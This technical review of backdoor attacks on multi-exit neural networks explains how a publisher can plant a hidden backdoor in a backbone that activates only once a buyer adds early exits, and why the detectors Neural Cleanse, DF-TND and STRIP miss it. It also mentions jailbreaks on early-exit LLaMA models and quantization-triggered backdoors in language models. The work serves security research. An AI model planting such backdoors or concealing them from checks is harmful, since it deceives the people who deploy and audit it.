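# Backdoor Attacks on Multi-Exit Neural Networks in Edge Computing

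## Multi-exit networks at the edge and how backdoors work

A multi-exit neural network is a classifier that can give its answer partway through its computation. Engineers build such networks for edge computing, where software runs on or near the device that collects the data, such as a phone, camera or car. The device computes the first few layers, answers the easy inputs itself, and passes the hard ones to a distant server. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a network. The backdoored network classifies ordinary inputs correctly but gives an answer the attacker chose whenever a particular pattern appears in the input.

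A backdoor can enter a multi-exit network through the supply chain. Training a good network takes a lot of data and computing time, so a company that wants a multi-exit network may download or buy an ordinary one and add the early exits itself. Whoever published the ordinary network may then have some influence over the predictions those exits make.

### Layers, exits and the exit threshold

An image classifier turns a picture into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, the paper that introduced backdoor attacks on neural networks, write the output of layer i as

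a_i = φ(w_i a_{i−1} + b_i)

Here a_{i−1} is the output of the layer before, the weights w_i and constants b_i come from training, and φ is a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces one score z for each possible label, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The answer is the label with the largest p, and that p is the confidence. In a made-up example with three labels, scores of 4, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 0.94, while scores of 2, 1 and 0 give 0.67.

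An ordinary network gives an answer only at its final layer. A multi-exit network keeps that network as its backbone and adds exits, which are small classifiers that each compute a softmax from the output of an intermediate layer. The operator sets an exit threshold. If the confidence at an exit reaches the threshold, computation stops and that exit's label becomes the answer. Otherwise the next layers run. With a threshold of 0.9, the input that scored 4, 1 and 0 would stop at this exit, and the one that scored 2, 1 and 0 would continue to the next layers.

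High confidence doesn't guarantee a correct answer. *Shallow-Deep Networks* (Kaya, Hong and Dumitras, 2018) reports the final-layer confidence of VGG-16, a standard image network, on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Confidence averaged 0.93 on correct answers and 0.71 on wrong ones, but 980 of the 4,135 misclassified images had higher confidence than the average correct answer. The exit test only measures how far one label stands out from the rest, so an input will pass it if an attacker can make the wrong label stand out at an early exit.

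### How the designs developed

*BranchyNet* (Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung, 2017) added one or two exits to three well-known image networks and trained the exits and backbone together, minimising a weighted sum of the errors at all exits. An input leaves when the entropy of its label probabilities, −Σ p log p, falls below the threshold; this rule replaces the one based on the top probability. Entropy is low when one label takes nearly all of the probability. For example, it is 0.27 for the invented scores of 4, 1 and 0, and 0.83 for 2, 1 and 0.

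How much time early exits save depends heavily on the task. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 94% of test images left a small network at its first exit, and the average run on a CPU became 5.4 times faster. CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, was harder. With a 110-layer backbone, 41.5% of images left at the first exit and 44.7% went through the whole network. The average run became 1.9 times faster, and accuracy fell from 80.7% to 79.2%.

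Joint training changes the backbone, so it is not much use to somebody who wants to keep a finished network as it is. Kaya and colleagues designed the shallow-deep network (SDN) for that case. The conversion goes like this:

1. Pick the layers closest to 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of the backbone's total computation.
2. Attach an exit to each. An exit consists of a pooling step, which shrinks each map of features to at most 4 × 4 numbers, and a single layer of weights that turns the result into label scores.
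3. Freeze the backbone, so that training cannot alter its weights, and train only the exits on labelled images.

Training the exits took 25 passes through the data, compared with 100 for the original networks, and each pass was faster. The exits add very little computation per input, but they do add memory. VGG-16 grew from 21.2 to 26.8 million parameters, and MobileNet, which was designed for phones, grew from 3.4 to 11.2 million. On a small device, the tripling of MobileNet's size could matter more than the added computation.

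Kaya and colleagues also trained backbone and exits jointly, and compared accuracy when the average input could use at most half of the original computation:

| Backbone and dataset | Original network | Frozen backbone, exits only | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.1% | 92.8% | 93.2% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 91.9% | 84.5% | 91.4% |
| VGG-16, Tiny ImageNet | 58.6% | 44.2% | 56.2% |

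Training only the exits on a frozen network takes few resources and sometimes loses almost no accuracy, but it can also lose 14 points. A team with enough data and hardware therefore has a good reason to prefer joint training. Freezing matters for security because it carries the intermediate layers of the released model (the ordinary network as its publisher distributed it) unchanged into the converted model (the multi-exit network that the user builds from it). If the publisher shaped those layers maliciously, training the exits on clean data does not change them. An exit-activated backdoor relies on these unchanged layers to take effect in the converted model, though it has no effect in the released one.

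*SPINN* (Laskaridis, Venieris and colleagues, 2020) applies multi-exit networks to edge computing by running part of the network on a device and part on a server. It places six exits at the same fractions of the computation, but trains the backbone and exits jointly from scratch because this gave higher accuracy than training them separately. Joint training takes 1.2 to 2.5 times the resources needed to train the original network. Across the networks tested, raising the threshold raised accuracy and lowering it let more inputs leave early, so the operator can trade accuracy against speed by adjusting the threshold alone.

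The designs also differ in what happens when no exit reaches the threshold. Teerapittayanon and colleagues use the final layer's answer. Kaya and colleagues, like Laskaridis and colleagues, use the answer with the highest confidence anywhere in the network, so an early exit can supply the answer without reaching the threshold.

Recent systems still use these parts. *Adaptive AI* (2026), on multi-exit networks for small vision devices, describes a confidence or accuracy threshold as the traditional exit criterion, and lists refinements such as a separate threshold for each exit, stored in a lookup table. It also reports that joint training remains awkward, because the errors at different exits pull the shared weights in conflicting directions. Guan, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *UniExit*, drop confidence from the decision altogether. Their controller runs before each exit and predicts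 how long the next stretch of the network will take, given the current clock speeds and load of the device. It continues if

time used so far + predicted time to the next exit + safety margin ≤ time allowed

and otherwise takes the exit at hand. On two Nvidia Jetson boards, small computers for embedded AI, and on an edge-cloud platform, the controller met more than 95% of deadlines when one workload ran at a time. The same controller handles a language model of about a billion parameters, LLaMA 3.2-1B, where each of the 16 layers is a possible exit and all of them share the model's original output layer. Nobody trains new exits in that case. Under a timing rule of this sort an attacker gains nothing by raising the confidence at an early exit, though a wrong label there still reaches the user whenever time runs short.

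Li, Liu and colleagues, in *Auditing Membership Leakages of Multi-Exit Networks*, point to development work on multi-exit networks at Intel and research at Microsoft and Huawei. These examples show commercial interest, but not how many products contain multi-exit networks or how many of those networks started from a downloaded backbone.

### Dividing a network between a device and a server

Distributed inference runs the first layers of a network on a device and the rest on a server, with the network divided at the cut layer. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe this arrangement for an SDN in *Mind Your Heart*. The shallow layers and their exits sit on the device, and the deeper layers sit in the cloud. An input that passes the threshold on the device is not sent to the cloud. For any other input, the device sends the cut layer's output to the server, which runs the remaining layers.

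An invented example shows where the saving comes from. Suppose the device part takes 5 ms, and upload plus the server part take 50 ms. Every input pays the 5 ms. If 60% of inputs exit on the device, only the remaining 40% pay the other 50 ms, and the average is

5 + 0.4 × 50 = 25 ms

Each input takes 5 ms if it exits on the device and 55 ms if it doesn't, so the average latency depends only on the share of inputs that exit early. Every ten percentage points of inputs that fail to exit add 5 ms to the average, which reaches 55 ms if none exit. An efficiency backdoor aims to reduce this share with a trigger that makes the network compute longer rather than answer wrongly.

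An outsider can also easily observe the difference between 5 and 55 ms. Li and colleagues sent inputs to multi-exit networks, clustered the response times, and recovered the exits' depths with almost 100% accuracy. Keeping the exit positions secret is therefore weak protection against anyone who can query the running system.

Real links are less steady than the one in the example, and most of the engineering deals with that. The scheduler of Laskaridis and colleagues chooses the cut layer and the exit threshold together at run time, using the measured network speed and the load on both machines. It uses only one cut, since the final answer is tiny and a second transfer would just add delay, and it compresses the data before sending it. They report up to twice the throughput of earlier device-and-server systems. One exit always stays on the device so that it can still produce an answer when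 the connection drops. This is sensible for a drone avoiding obstacles, but it also means that during an outage the shallow layers produce the final answer, and the deeper layers could not correct the effect of a backdoor in them.

*DistrEE* (2025) spreads a multi-exit network over several edge devices and tests this in simulations, with timings from a laptop. In *Dynamic Adaptive Partitioning of Deep Neural Networks Based on Early Exit Mechanism*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025) test their system on a small vehicle with a Raspberry Pi computer. They report up to 9.9 times the throughput of running everything on the device, with an accuracy loss below 1.2%, but the same summary gives latency reductions under 8%, which are hard to reconcile with the throughput figure. The cut layer and the exit threshold in these systems change with network conditions, so an experiment that fixes both tests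 only one of the configurations that such a device would use in a day.

### What a backdoor is and how researchers measure it

The usual way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. The attacker takes a small share of the training images, stamps a trigger on each, changes their labels to the target label (the answer the attacker wants), and trains as normal. Dong and colleagues write the stamping step as a masking formula:

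x' = x(1 − m) + pm

Here x is the original image, p is the pattern, and m is a mask the same size as the image. The multiplication works pixel by pixel. Where m is 0 the pixel keeps its original value, and where m is 1 the pattern replaces it. For a white square in a corner, the mask is 1 inside the square and 0 everywhere else, and the pattern is white. At test time the attacker applies the same formula to any image, or puts a physical version of the pattern in front of the camera. Gu and colleagues showed that a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign can serve as a trigger, and that the backdoor lowered accuracy on ordinary signs by less than one percentage point.

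Backdoor attacks are evaluated by clean accuracy, which is the accuracy on inputs without the trigger, and attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the target label. An attacker wants a high ASR, but also high clean accuracy, because the buyer of a network normally checks only clean accuracy.

ASR figures depend on whether the test set includes images that already belong to the target class. Kaya and colleagues tested a backdoored VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, with a white square as the trigger and "dog" as the target label. Clean accuracy was 92%. With the square present, the network classified 98% of images as "dog" and 12% correctly. Those figures add up to 110%, presumably because a tenth of the test images are dogs and count towards both. Counted this way, a network with no backdoor would have an ASR of around 10%. Excluding images that already belong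 to the target class avoids the problem.

The same experiment gives the first connection between exits and backdoors, and it favours the defender. Kaya and colleagues converted the backdoored network to an SDN with its weights frozen, and found that the fourth of six exits classified 87% of the triggered images correctly, compared with 76% at the fifth, 38% at the sixth and 12% at the final layer. The backdoor evidently took effect late in the network. With the exit threshold at 0.8, most triggered images exited before that point. The network classified 84% of them correctly and only 17% as "dog", and more than half of that 17% were probably images of real dogs. However, the experiment covered only one backbone and one trigger, and the attack targeted the final layer. An attacker who expects the buyer to add exits can target the shallow layers instead.

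Clean accuracy reveals little about a backdoor because the buyer's test images don't contain the trigger. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) calculates how much clean accuracy falls in a very simple model that can be solved completely, a single artificial neuron with a quadratic term. The loss scales with π², where π is the poisoned fraction of the class under attack. At π = 0.01, that is one ten-thousandth, times a constant that depends on the data. If the attacker has a hundred times fewer poisoned samples, a purely linear model needs a trigger ten times stronger, while a model that learns its own features needs one about 3.2 times stronger. Experiments with a real neural network on MNIST and CIFAR-10 also show that feature learning makes the attack easier, but the exact exponents come from the one-neuron model.

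Backdoors can also survive when a user retrains the network for a different task. Gu and colleagues planted one in a classifier for US traffic signs and then retrained the network to recognise Swedish signs. Accuracy on the Swedish signs was still 25% lower on average when the trigger was present.

### Detecting a backdoor, detecting a triggered input, removing a backdoor

Dong and colleagues sort the defences into detection and removal. But detection covers two different tasks, and a good result on one is not evidence of a good result on the other.

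Backdoor detection checks the whole network before deployment. Neural Cleanse, a widely used method, searches for patterns that could be triggers. A model marketplace can run such a scan once and attach a certificate to the model. Triggered-input detection checks each image while the system runs and accepts or rejects it, but leaves the backdoor in the network. It can raise false alarms on clean images and miss triggered ones. It must also be fast on a multi-exit network, where a 20 ms check would increase a 5 ms response time to 25 ms.

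Removing a backdoor means changing the weights, for example through further training on clean data. The defender can do this without first confirming that a backdoor exists. Removal succeeds if the ASR is low afterwards and clean accuracy is intact. Dong and colleagues argue that platforms generally leave removal to the buyer because it can reduce accuracy.

Multi-exit networks are harder to check for backdoors because the model changes after release. A marketplace can scan the released model, but the converted model does not exist yet. The buyer can check the converted model and measure clean accuracy at every exit, but cannot measure the attack success rate (ASR) without the trigger, which only the attacker has. Researchers can report an ASR because they act as both attacker and buyer.

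### Where an attacker can act

In the central case, the attacker publishes the backbone. Dong and colleagues assume that the attacker has a clean trained network and at least part of its training data, but no access to the buyer's data or to the training of the exits. An attacker whom the buyer pays to train the entire multi-exit network has far more freedom. In Gu and colleagues' outsourcing scenario, the trainer can poison data, change the training procedure or set weights by hand, as long as the returned network has the agreed architecture and reaches the agreed accuracy.

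Split learning also lets an attacker act from inside the training process, as a dishonest participant. Several parties train one network together, each holding some of its layers, and exchange intermediate outputs and error signals across the cut layer so that nobody has to share raw data. Finally, an attacker with access to the running device may alter the weights stored in its memory after all earlier checks are complete. A certificate for the original file would then no longer apply to the network in use.

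| Where the attacker acts | What the attacker controls | What the victim can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the backbone | All weights of the released model and the data behind them; neither the exits nor the data that trains them | Weights and intermediate outputs of the released model; clean accuracy before and after conversion |
| Training the multi-exit network | Weights of backbone and exits, the training data and the training procedure | The finished network, its clean accuracy at each exit and the share of clean inputs that leave there; not the training run |
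| Taking part in split training | Their own layers and data, and the values they send across the cut layer | The victim's own layers and data, and the values that arrive at the cut layer; not the other party's layers |
| Altering weights in memory | Some of the stored weights of a network already in service | Current weights against a trusted copy or checksum; answers and exit rates during use |

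## Attack experiments: a hidden backdoor that early exits activate

A publisher who controls only the backbone can control many of the predictions of a multi-exit network that someone else builds on it. Dong and colleagues showed this with three backbones and four image datasets, and they describe their method as the first backdoor attack on multi-exit networks assembled at deployment. They cite earlier backdoors that stay inactive until the user compresses the network by pruning (deleting weights) or quantization (storing weights with fewer bits). Unlike compression, SDN conversion leaves the published weights unchanged.

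Dong and colleagues' result suggests that early exits can't be relied on to protect against backdoors. Early exits did protect against them in Kaya and colleagues' test, but Dong and colleagues aimed their backdoor at the early layers and tried to keep the final layer normal. *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers* (2024) still lists early exits among the defences.

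### What the attacker knows and controls

The attacker might be a company that trains and sells networks, or a third party who obtains a clean network, adds the backdoor and republishes it. Either way, the attacker needs some training data. Dong and colleagues suggest that 1% of the original training set could be enough to poison, but they don't report how ASR changes with the amount.

The attacker has no access to the victim's data or training and doesn't know where the exits will go. Before the victim gets the network, a marketplace may scan it for backdoors, though none of the three detectors in the study raised an alarm. Once the system is running, the attacker has to get the trigger into its input, for example by putting a sticker on a traffic sign.

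Some of the other assumptions help the attacker. The victim is assumed to follow the public SDN procedure with a frozen backbone, so the attacker can build very similar exits. The victim's data are also assumed to come from the same distribution as the attacker's. The attack is of no use to the attacker if the victim runs the network without exits.

### How the attacker prepares the backbone

The preparation has three stages:

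1. Attach surrogate exits to the clean backbone. These are stand-ins for the exits that the victim will add later, and the attacker trains them on clean images.
2. Freeze the surrogate exits and alter the backbone, so that triggered images receive the target label at those exits.
3. Remove the surrogate exits and publish the backbone as an ordinary network.

Since the attacker doesn't know which layers the victim will choose, the surrogate exits cover every layer in the first 80% of the backbone. Dong and colleagues count these as 22 of 28 layers for ResNet-56, 11 of 14 for VGG-16 and 12 of 15 for MobileNet. They leave out the last 20% because an exit there saves hardly any computing time and tampering so close to the output would affect the released model's answers.

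In the second stage the attacker minimises

L = L_B + λL_S

L_B, the backdoor term, sums the cross-entropy between the target label and each surrogate exit's output over the poisoned images. Cross-entropy is −log p, where p is the probability that the exit assigns to the target label, so it is 2.3 when p is 0.1 and about 0.1 when p is 0.9. Making L_B small therefore changes the label at the early exits and gives it enough confidence to pass an exit threshold. L_S, the stealth term, is meant to keep the deeper layers normal, and λ sets its weight relative to L_B.

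### Why exits trained on clean data give the target label

The victim's exits are trained without triggered images, and nobody tampers with their weights. They give triggered images the target label because the altered shallow layers produce similar outputs for triggered images and for images of the target class.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a shallow layer outputs two numbers per image, (1, 0) for a clean stop sign and (0, 1) for a clean speed-limit sign. A victim trains an exit that multiplies each number by 4 to get the scores for the two labels. A clean stop sign scores 4 and 0, so the exit predicts "stop" with a confidence of 0.98. But the attacker has altered the backbone so that a stop sign with the trigger produces (0.1, 0.9). Its scores are 0.4 and 3.6, so the exit predicts "speed limit" with a confidence of 0.96. If another victim's exit multiplies the two numbers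 by 6 and 4 instead, it still predicts "speed limit", with a confidence of 0.95. Any exit that separates the two kinds of clean sign well is likely to misclassify the triggered stop sign in the same way.

L_B doesn't guarantee this, because it only involves the surrogate exits. The altered backbone could in principle depend on some quirk of those exits that the victim's exits don't share. The high ASR with newly trained exits suggests that this mostly didn't happen. But those exits had the same structure as the surrogates and were trained on similar data, so the test was fairly easy to pass.

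The released model also has to recover the true class of an image after its shallow layers have made it look like another class. This is possible because an SDN exit uses only a shrunken copy of each feature map, while the next backbone layer receives the whole map. The whole map could still contain enough detail about the original object even if the shrunken copy looks like the target class.

Early exits and the final layer can disagree even in networks that haven't been tampered with. In *Dynamic Neural Network is All You Need*, Haque and Yang (2023) searched for small changes to individual images that would alter the label at every early exit but not the final answer. On CIFAR-10 they succeeded for 81% of images with ResNet-56, 35% with VGG-16 and 11% with MobileNet. On CIFAR-100 the figures were between 86% and 97%. They attribute the low MobileNet figure to its last two exits, which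 were only two layers apart and so were hard to make disagree. Their attack computes a new change for every image, while a backdoor uses one fixed trigger and altered weights, so these percentages don't apply to backdoors. The results do make it less surprising that a backdoored network can give one answer at an early exit and another at the end.

### Two gaps in the published objective

As printed, the stealth term L_S would always be zero, so λ would have no effect. Dong and colleagues define n, the number of surrogate exits, as ⌊pN⌋ (pN rounded down), where N is the number of layers and p is 0.8. The sum for L_S runs from ⌊pN⌋ + 1 to n, so it contains no terms. For VGG-16, it would run from 12 to 11.

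This is probably a misprint, with N intended as the upper limit. The sum would then cover layers 12 to 14 of VGG-16. Layers 12 and 13 have no surrogate exits, so the term would compare only the final layer's output with the correct label.

Even with the limit fixed, the objective has a gap, because L_S uses only clean images. Training on these images makes the deep layers give the target label to anything that looks like the target class. Triggered images already look like the target class when they reach the deep layers, and no term in the objective trains those layers to restore the true class. An ordinary backdoored network also trains on many clean, correctly labeled images, yet its final layer still gives triggered images the target label. Under the objective as printed, the released model would probably do the same, at least fairly often.

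It almost never did. With the trigger present, the released models gave the target label to between 0% and 1.8% of test images, and the true class to between 50.8% and 86.2%. (For Tiny ImageNet an answer counted as correct if the true class was among the top five.)

Triggered images received the target label so rarely that part of the training may have pushed them away from it. The released VGG-16 for CIFAR-10 misclassified 32.6% of triggered images. An even spread of these errors over the nine wrong labels would have given each 3.6%, but the target label received 0.1%. It also fell below its even share in four of the other five tests on ten-class datasets. This is only a hint, because errors are rarely spread evenly. The attacker could have caused this pattern by also training the final layer on triggered images with their true labels, but the published objective has no term for that.

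It is also unclear which images they counted. Their ASR formula includes images that already belong to the target class. On CIFAR-10, a network that classifies about two thirds of triggered images correctly should give the target label to roughly 7% of the test set just by classifying those images correctly. Either they excluded those images, or the released model misclassified nearly all of them when the trigger was present.

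The trigger also lowered the released VGG-16's accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 88.8% on clean images to 67.4% on triggered ones. Dong and colleagues attribute the drop to the trigger hiding part of the picture. That seems doubtful, because the pattern covers less than 5% of the image, in a corner. They don't report how the original clean network performs on the same triggered images, which would show how much of the 21-point loss comes from the covering.

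### How often the attack worked

Dong and colleagues used CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet, SVHN (photographs of house-number digits) and GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes). The trigger was always a 7 × 7 checkerboard in the bottom right corner. Acting as the victim, they trained new exits on clean data and put one at every layer from a starting layer up to the 80% mark. The starting layer ranged from 2 to 7.

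ASR ranged from 80.1% to 98.4% for ResNet-56, from 77.9% to 99.9% for VGG-16 and from 40.5% to 99.8% for MobileNet. The table gives the figures for the earliest and latest starting points.

| Dataset | ResNet-56, first exit at layer 2 / layer 7 | VGG-16, first exit at layer 2 / layer 7 | MobileNet, first exit at layer 2 / layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80.1% / 84.6% | 77.9% / 95.9% | 57.8% / 79.3% |
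| SVHN | 94.8% / 96.1% | 98.4% / 99.0% | 40.5% / 99.1% |
| GTSRB | 85.4% / 93.4% | 90.5% / 90.5% | 52.3% / 64.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 87.1% / 87.2% | 92.7% / 93.1% | 41.1% / 95.5% |

The attack is strong on ResNet-56 and VGG-16. Even the worst MobileNet result would let an attacker succeed about two times in five, which is enough if the system classifies the same object repeatedly. However, the paper doesn't report how much the results vary across repeated training runs, so small differences between neighbouring values may not mean much.

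The loss in clean accuracy was modest, with the released models ranging from 0.2 points better to 3.3 points worse than the original networks. Dong and colleagues slightly understate the loss in their text. They put it below one point on SVHN and GTSRB, but their results show losses of 1.5 points for VGG-16 on SVHN and 1.7 for MobileNet on GTSRB. They also state that the backdoor has little effect on the converted model's clean accuracy, but their accuracy table covers only the released model. The converted model's accuracy would matter more to a buyer who measures accuracy after adding the exits.

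### How the exit rate limits the attack

The ASR of a converted model depends on how many triggered inputs leave early, as well as on what the exits answer. Let e be the share of triggered inputs that exit early, a the share of those that receive the target label, and b the share that receive it among inputs that go all the way to the final layer. Then

ASR = e·a + (1 − e)·b

With invented values of e = 0.9, a = 0.95 and b = 0.01,

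ASR = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.856

The backdoor is designed to keep b close to zero, which makes the ASR roughly e times a. The attack therefore cannot succeed much more often than triggered inputs exit early. An ordinary backdoor doesn't have this limit, because it works no matter how far the input travels through the network.

Dong and colleagues report neither e nor a, but their figures put a lower limit on e. The final layer of the released VGG-16 for SVHN assigned the target label to 0.0% of triggered images, and conversion doesn't change that layer. The converted model, with its first exit at layer 3, reached an ASR of 99.9%, so early exits must have classified nearly all triggered images. By the same reasoning, early exits classified at least 87% of triggered images for ResNet-56 on Tiny ImageNet.

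In the SDN design, an early exit can supply the answer even when no exit reaches the threshold. When this happens, b can be higher than the final layer's own rate, and the limits above apply to all inputs that an early exit answered, including those that never reached the threshold.

The formula also helps to explain why ASR often rises when the victim leaves out the earliest exits. Each exit catches its own share of the triggered inputs and has its own target-label rate. Take an invented network in which an exit at layer 2 catches 30% of triggered inputs and gives 60% of them the target label. Later exits catch another 60% and give 97% of them the target label, and the remaining 10% reach the final layer, where b is 0.01. Then

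ASR = 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.763

If the victim removes the exit at layer 2 and all of its inputs leave at later exits instead, the result is

ASR = 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.874

A low target-label rate at the earliest exits is plausible because layers near the input combine only neighbouring pixels, so a trigger in the corner has little effect on the rest of the feature map. On a 32 × 32 image, the 7 × 7 checkerboard fits inside one cell of the 4 × 4 grid that an exit uses, and the other fifteen cells still represent the real object. Later layers spread the trigger's influence more widely.

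MobileNet fits this explanation best. On SVHN, its ASR rose from 40.5% with the first exit at layer 2 to 94.6% with the first exit at layer 5. Dong and colleagues attribute MobileNet's low ASR to its architecture, which learns more slowly and generalises less well, making the trigger harder to implant. But the victim chooses the exits after the network is released. Assuming they tested the same released model at each first-exit position, the backdoor was already in the backbone and the earliest exits masked it.

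The paper says that on Tiny ImageNet, starting anywhere from layer 2 to layer 6 makes no difference because very few images exit that early. This is true for ResNet-56 and VGG-16, but not for MobileNet, where the ASR went from 41.1% to 99.8% over the same range.

The rise also has exceptions, such as VGG-16 on GTSRB, which peaked at 94.7% with the first exit at layer 3 and fell to 90.5% at layer 7. Removing exits gives a triggered input fewer chances to exit early, so e may fall even while a rises. Exit rates for each layer would show whether this happened.

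### Conditions the experiments left out

The exit threshold is the most obvious one. *A Panda?* (2020), on attacks that slow multi-exit networks down, notes that conservative thresholds lead to fewer early exits. With a = 0.95 and b = 0.01 as before, an e of 0.5 gives an ASR of 0.48, and an e of 0.2 gives about 0.20. An operator might therefore weaken the backdoor considerably just by raising the threshold. But the attack trains the backbone to produce high confidence in the target label at early exits, so e might hardly change until the threshold is very high. Dong and colleagues did not vary the threshold, so their results can't distinguish between these possibilities.

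More exits also give a triggered input more chances to pass the threshold. The tested ResNet-56 had 21 exits, starting at layer 2, while the standard SDN design has six. The victim's exits sat at layers where the attacker had placed surrogates. This overlap is fair because the attacker's surrogates covered the whole range, but sparse exits are closer to what people build.

Dong and colleagues argue that other multi-exit designs are vulnerable to the same attack, because any exit attached to the altered layers will receive the same altered output. They tested only SDNs, and the argument seems strongest for designs that also freeze the backbone. Training a backbone and its exits together from scratch, as Laskaridis and colleagues do for SPINN, would discard the published weights, including the backdoor. An exit with several layers of its own might also recover the true class from the full feature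 map, as the deep layers apparently can.

All of the computation ran on one server with eight graphics cards, rather than being split between a device and a remote server. Such a split could help or hurt the attacker. During an outage, the ASR depends only on the exits on the device. If those are the earliest exits, the MobileNet results suggest that many triggered inputs would still be classified correctly. The checkerboard was also always added to image files. The claim that a sticker on a real sign would work is reasonable given Gu and colleagues' Post-it note, but the experiments did not test a physical sticker with a camera.

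### A related attack that manipulates only the backbone

No independent replication of these experiments seems to have appeared by October 2026. The nearest test is in *Weaponizing the Exit* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a privacy attack. A cloud provider supplies a network that sends images with a sensitive property, such as photographs of white men, to one exit. The provider measures the response time to work out which exit an image used, and so learns whether the image has the property without seeing the image or the network's answer.

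In most of Tian and colleagues' experiments, the provider supplies the whole multi-exit network, but in one variant it supplies only a VGG-16 backbone and users train their own exits. The provider first trains the backbone using stand-in exits, much as in the backdoor attack, and assumes that users will put at least one exit in the last 40% of the layers. To simulate the users, the researchers inserted four to six exits at random positions and repeated this five times.

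The manipulation still worked, but less well. Precision, the share of images at the designated exits that had the property, stayed above 64%. Recall, the share of images with the property that went to those exits, was 69.9% for greyscale images in CIFAR-10 and 54.3% for white men in a set of face photographs. Recall had been 85.0% and 79.5% when the provider also controlled the exits. Not knowing the exits may therefore make an attack less effective, and the backdoor attack could weaken similarly if victims used a few randomly placed exits.

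Tian and colleagues also varied the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99, which the backdoor study did not do, although only for networks whose exits the provider had trained. Precision stayed above 80% throughout, and recall stayed above 67% except at a threshold of 0.99 on CIFAR-10. Manipulated confidence can therefore remain effective across a wide range of thresholds. These results don't provide an estimate of the backdoor's ASR, because they come from a different attack that has no target label and fails if an image exits too early.

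### Language models and other kinds of conversion

As of October 2026, there also appears to be no published exit-activated backdoor in a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. The closest study is about jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce content it was trained to refuse. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) tested an automated jailbreak method on two LLaMA models with early exits. On the LLaMA 3 model, the attack succeeded on 4% of one benchmark's requests at the earliest exit and 28% at full depth. On the LLaMA 2 model, success rose only gently with depth, and the early exits gave little protection.

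Those models contained no planted backdoors, so the study provides little evidence about whether an attack like Dong and colleagues' would work on them. It does suggest that the gap between early and final behaviour varies a lot from one backbone to another. Language models may also make one part of the attack easier. In Guan and colleagues' LLaMA system, every exit uses the model's original output layer, so the publisher would know all the exits in advance.

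Recent work on language models has focused on quantization instead. *AGENTQ* (2026) considers a publisher who uploads a full-precision model and a victim who quantizes it and lets it use software tools. The publisher cannot access the victim's software or see any queries. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) goes further by requiring no trigger in the input, since quantizing the model is enough to activate the harmful behaviour.

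*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) reports the same before-and-after pattern as the exit-activated backdoor. ASR was negligible with 32-bit weights and rose sharply after quantization to 8 bits, while an ordinary backdoor's ASR stayed close to 100% at every precision. Pruning also activated the backdoor, and removing 10% of the weights was enough to do so reliably in most of the networks tested.

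These results make the general strategy more credible, because several groups have now hidden a backdoor in a published model that a routine conversion activates. They are weaker evidence about early exits, because common quantization methods follow public rules that let the publisher work out roughly what the victim's weights will be. A publisher who targets early exits has to guess at classifiers that don't exist yet, and only the 2022 experiments have directly measured how well that works for a backdoor.

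## Detection and removal tests on the released model

Dong and colleagues ran three backdoor detectors (Neural Cleanse, DF-TND and STRIP) on their released models and tried two ways of removing the backdoor. The detectors found nothing, and the backdoor mostly survived both removal methods. The detectors were likely to miss it because all three rely on the network's final layer or the layer just before it, where an exit-activated backdoor has almost no effect.

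### What a tester can see at the final layer

Even a tester who had the correct trigger would learn little from it, because the released models almost never give triggered images the target label. The only visible oddity is lower accuracy on those images, with losses ranging from 4.5 points (VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet) to 22.0 points (MobileNet on GTSRB). Without a baseline from the original networks, it is unclear how much of this loss the backdoor caused. Any loss it did cause could be a clue for a tester, but none of the three detectors looks for a pattern that only causes mistakes.

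Clean accuracy is a weaker sign of a backdoor. The largest drop was 3.3 points, for MobileNet on Tiny ImageNet, although Dong and colleagues write that the drops on that dataset were below two points. A buyer would struggle to notice even a 3.3-point drop without the original network for comparison. If the attacker has republished somebody else's network, however, a buyer who recognises it can compare the two files directly.

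### Neural Cleanse: a search for small triggers

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, treat a backdoor as a shortcut. Making a clean network call every image a dog normally takes a large change to each image. If a backdoor has "dog" as its target label, a small patch is enough. The tester knows neither the trigger nor the target label, so the method runs a separate search for every label y:

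minimise ℓ(y, f(x')) + λ|m|

Here x' is a clean image x stamped with a pattern through a mask m, f(x') is the network's prediction, and ℓ is the cross-entropy between that prediction and y. |m| is the sum of the mask values, so it roughly counts the pixels that the pattern replaces. The search adjusts λ as it runs to find the smallest pattern that still makes the network classify more than 99% of clean images as y.

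This produces one candidate trigger per label, and the method then checks whether any candidate is unusually small:

anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the sizes from their median. Suppose ten labels have candidates of 15, 60, 62, 65, 68, 70, 72, 75, 78 and 80 pixels. The median is 69 and the MAD is 6.5, so the 15-pixel candidate has an index of 5.6. If it had 55 pixels instead, its index would be 1.5. Wang, Yao and colleagues flag a label when its candidate is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. In their tests, all six backdoored networks scored above 3 and all the clean ones scored below 2.

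The method needs clean labelled images, and it assumes that most labels have no backdoor. Dong and colleagues gave it the whole clean test set and got these indices for the released models:

| Dataset | ResNet-56 | VGG-16 | MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.032 | 1.311 | 1.560 |
| SVHN | 0.861 | 0.894 | 1.962 |
| GTSRB | 1.826 | 1.998 | 1.474 |

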